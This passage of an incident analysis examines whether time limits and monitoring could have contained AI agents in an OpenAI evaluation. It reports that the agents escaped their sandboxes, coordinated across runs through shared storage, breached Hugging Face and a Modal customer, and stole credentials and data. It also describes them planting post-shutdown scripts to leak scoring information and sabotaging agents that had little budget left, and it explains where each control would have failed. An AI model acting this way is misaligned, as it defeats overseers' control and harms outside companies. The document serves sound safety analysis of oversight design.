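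At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many runs ended at the same moment, including those of the attack's main coordinators. There is no evidence that a time limit caused this, although it looks like one taking effect. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause, but they think some external process probably killed the runs, partly because they had not seen the agents discuss a point when many budgets would run out together.

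Whatever the cause, losing so many agents did not end the intrusion. Activity dropped considerably, but the remaining agents downloaded some of Hugging Face's source code about 23 hours later. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### How later runs take up earlier work

If another agent can read what a stopped run has saved elsewhere, it can continue from there with a fresh time budget.

On 9 July, about ten hours after one agent had set up the main message board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent openly passed on its notes and reasoned that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent went on to coordinate work by hundreds of agents, so from then on a limit on the first agent's run would have made little difference.

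Some agents also prepared for the end of their own runs by leaving scripts that would send information about the scoring process to the board after they had submitted their answers and shut down. Others looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin those agents' results. This is a side effect of limits on single runs, because an agent that is about to stop has less to lose.

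On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents in a separate evaluation run, using a different model, found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the server. They could do this whether or not any of the earlier runs were still going. This was the longest such gap, and it came after the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated, so the evidence for it comes mainly from OpenAI.

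Clearing the storage may not be enough either. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were already using improvised message boards, and it thinks this probably made the idea of a new board more obvious to the model. A habit learned in training carries over to every later run, even one that starts with empty storage.

For a group of runs that share storage, the time from the first start to the last stop has this ceiling:

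group time ≤ time between the first and last launch + limit on each run

OpenAI launched batches over roughly four days, from 7 to 11 July. With a 48-hour limit on each run, the group could have worked for about six days. Cutting the limit to one hour would only have reduced that to about four days. No agents would have been running at times, but the messages would have stayed on the server for the next batch. If a company never stops launching new runs, a limit on each run doesn't limit how long the group can work.

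### A hypothetical 48-hour limit

Suppose OpenAI had set a 48-hour limit, either on each run or on the whole evaluation. This comparison assumes that the first runs started at 21:00 UTC on 7 July, when the earliest transcripts begin, and that events otherwise followed the same timetable.

| What the limit covers | Runs from 7 July | Runs from 10 and 11 July | Situation at 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face's data was first exposed |
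|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | End on 9 July | Can last until 12 and 13 July | New agents are at work and can read the earlier messages |
| The whole evaluation | End on 9 July | Never start | No agents have been running for over 31 hours |

The limit on the whole evaluation would have ended it about 13 hours before agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board. It would not have prevented all harm to outsiders, because by 08:30 on 9 July, less than 36 hours after the start, agents were already running commands on a system belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

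The choice of 48 hours also relies on hindsight. A 96-hour limit would have seemed reasonable for an evaluation with budgets of many days, but it would have expired about five hours after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The limit would have to cover every evaluation that shares storage, whatever its name. If someone could start a second evaluation on the same server and get another 48 hours, the agents could resume where they had left off, as they did on 19 July. When the time runs out, the supervisor therefore has to stop the agents, block new launches and cut off the old storage.

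The supervisor also has to run somewhere the agents can't control, for the same reasons as in the AI Scientist's case. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. An administrator can normally start new jobs on a cluster and choose their deadlines, so a supervisor that depended on that cluster would no longer have been reliable.

A limit of this kind can interfere with OpenAI's aim of measuring the most that its models could do, since UK AISI's budget tests suggest that stopping early can hide successes on hard tasks. Keeping each run's storage separate would allow longer runs without letting one agent build on another's work. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents in this way. A limit on the group is mainly useful as a backstop in case that isolation fails.

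### Whether less time means less harm

The exposure argument, that less running time means less harm, holds only if harm builds up slowly relative to the time limit and stops when the process stops.

OpenAI's data provide some support for the argument. Models allowed more reasoning tokens were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the message board. Much of this probably came from agents that were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Stopping stuck agents would give them less time to look for ways around the task.

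But even a small percentage of the agents can be a lot of agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the board would be 4% of them. If a shorter limit had cut that to 0.5%, there would still have been 150. By comparison, the main board had only 53 active agents three hours after its first message, and they had already posted more than a thousand messages.

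The hours that the agents needed for each step show how quickly the harm built up:

| Step | Time (UTC) | Hours since the first runs began |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the new server | 8 July, 16:01 | 19 |
| First commands on the Modal customer's system | 9 July, 08:30 | 36 |
| Hugging Face credentials posted on the board | 10 July, 09:41 | 61 |
| First confidential data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 80 |
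| First commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 91 |
| Administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters | 12 July | Under 104 |
| Source code downloaded | 13 July, 00:50 | 124 |

The agents needed more than three days to get any confidential data out of Hugging Face, so a limit of two or three days on the whole group could have stopped them before they got any. They moved much faster after that. They posted Hugging Face's credentials on the board 26 minutes after the first data came out, and went from one compromised program to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

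An agent that started on 11 July also didn't have to repeat the first 80 hours. It could read about the earlier discoveries and join in, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents arriving during the attack did so very quickly. How long a run needs to do harm therefore depends on what earlier runs left behind. By 11 July, a run limited to two hours could have done serious damage, even though the same limit might have seemed safe on 8 July.

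Much of the harm also continued after the processes ended. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any run would last. The agents copied private data to outside services, where ending a run would not delete it. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Hugging Face also had to replace stolen credentials.

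The exposure argument works reasonably well for the first three days if the limit applies to the whole group. It works badly for a single run that inherits other agents' discoveries, and it doesn't apply to stolen data or to credentials that remain valid.

### Earlier alarms and automatic shutdown

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with the new safeguards in place. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

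This is encouraging, but the company tested its system on an incident it had already studied. The result also depends on what counts as leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's timeline lists outside internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the first data left Hugging Face. The test presumably counts from a later escape on the night of 9 July. If so, the alert would have come after the agents had entered the Modal customer's system.

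An alert also has to lead to a stop, and on 27 June it didn't. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI has since set stricter rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Meeting both targets would mean a pause within about an hour of detection. In a separate case in September, according to Business Today, the system flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

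OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond within "a short period of time", though it doesn't say how short. This time limit on the human response could stop an agent much sooner than a 48-hour limit would, but it applies only after an alert. The plan doesn't limit how long a run or an evaluation may last, so agents that never trigger an alert could continue for as long as their budgets allow.
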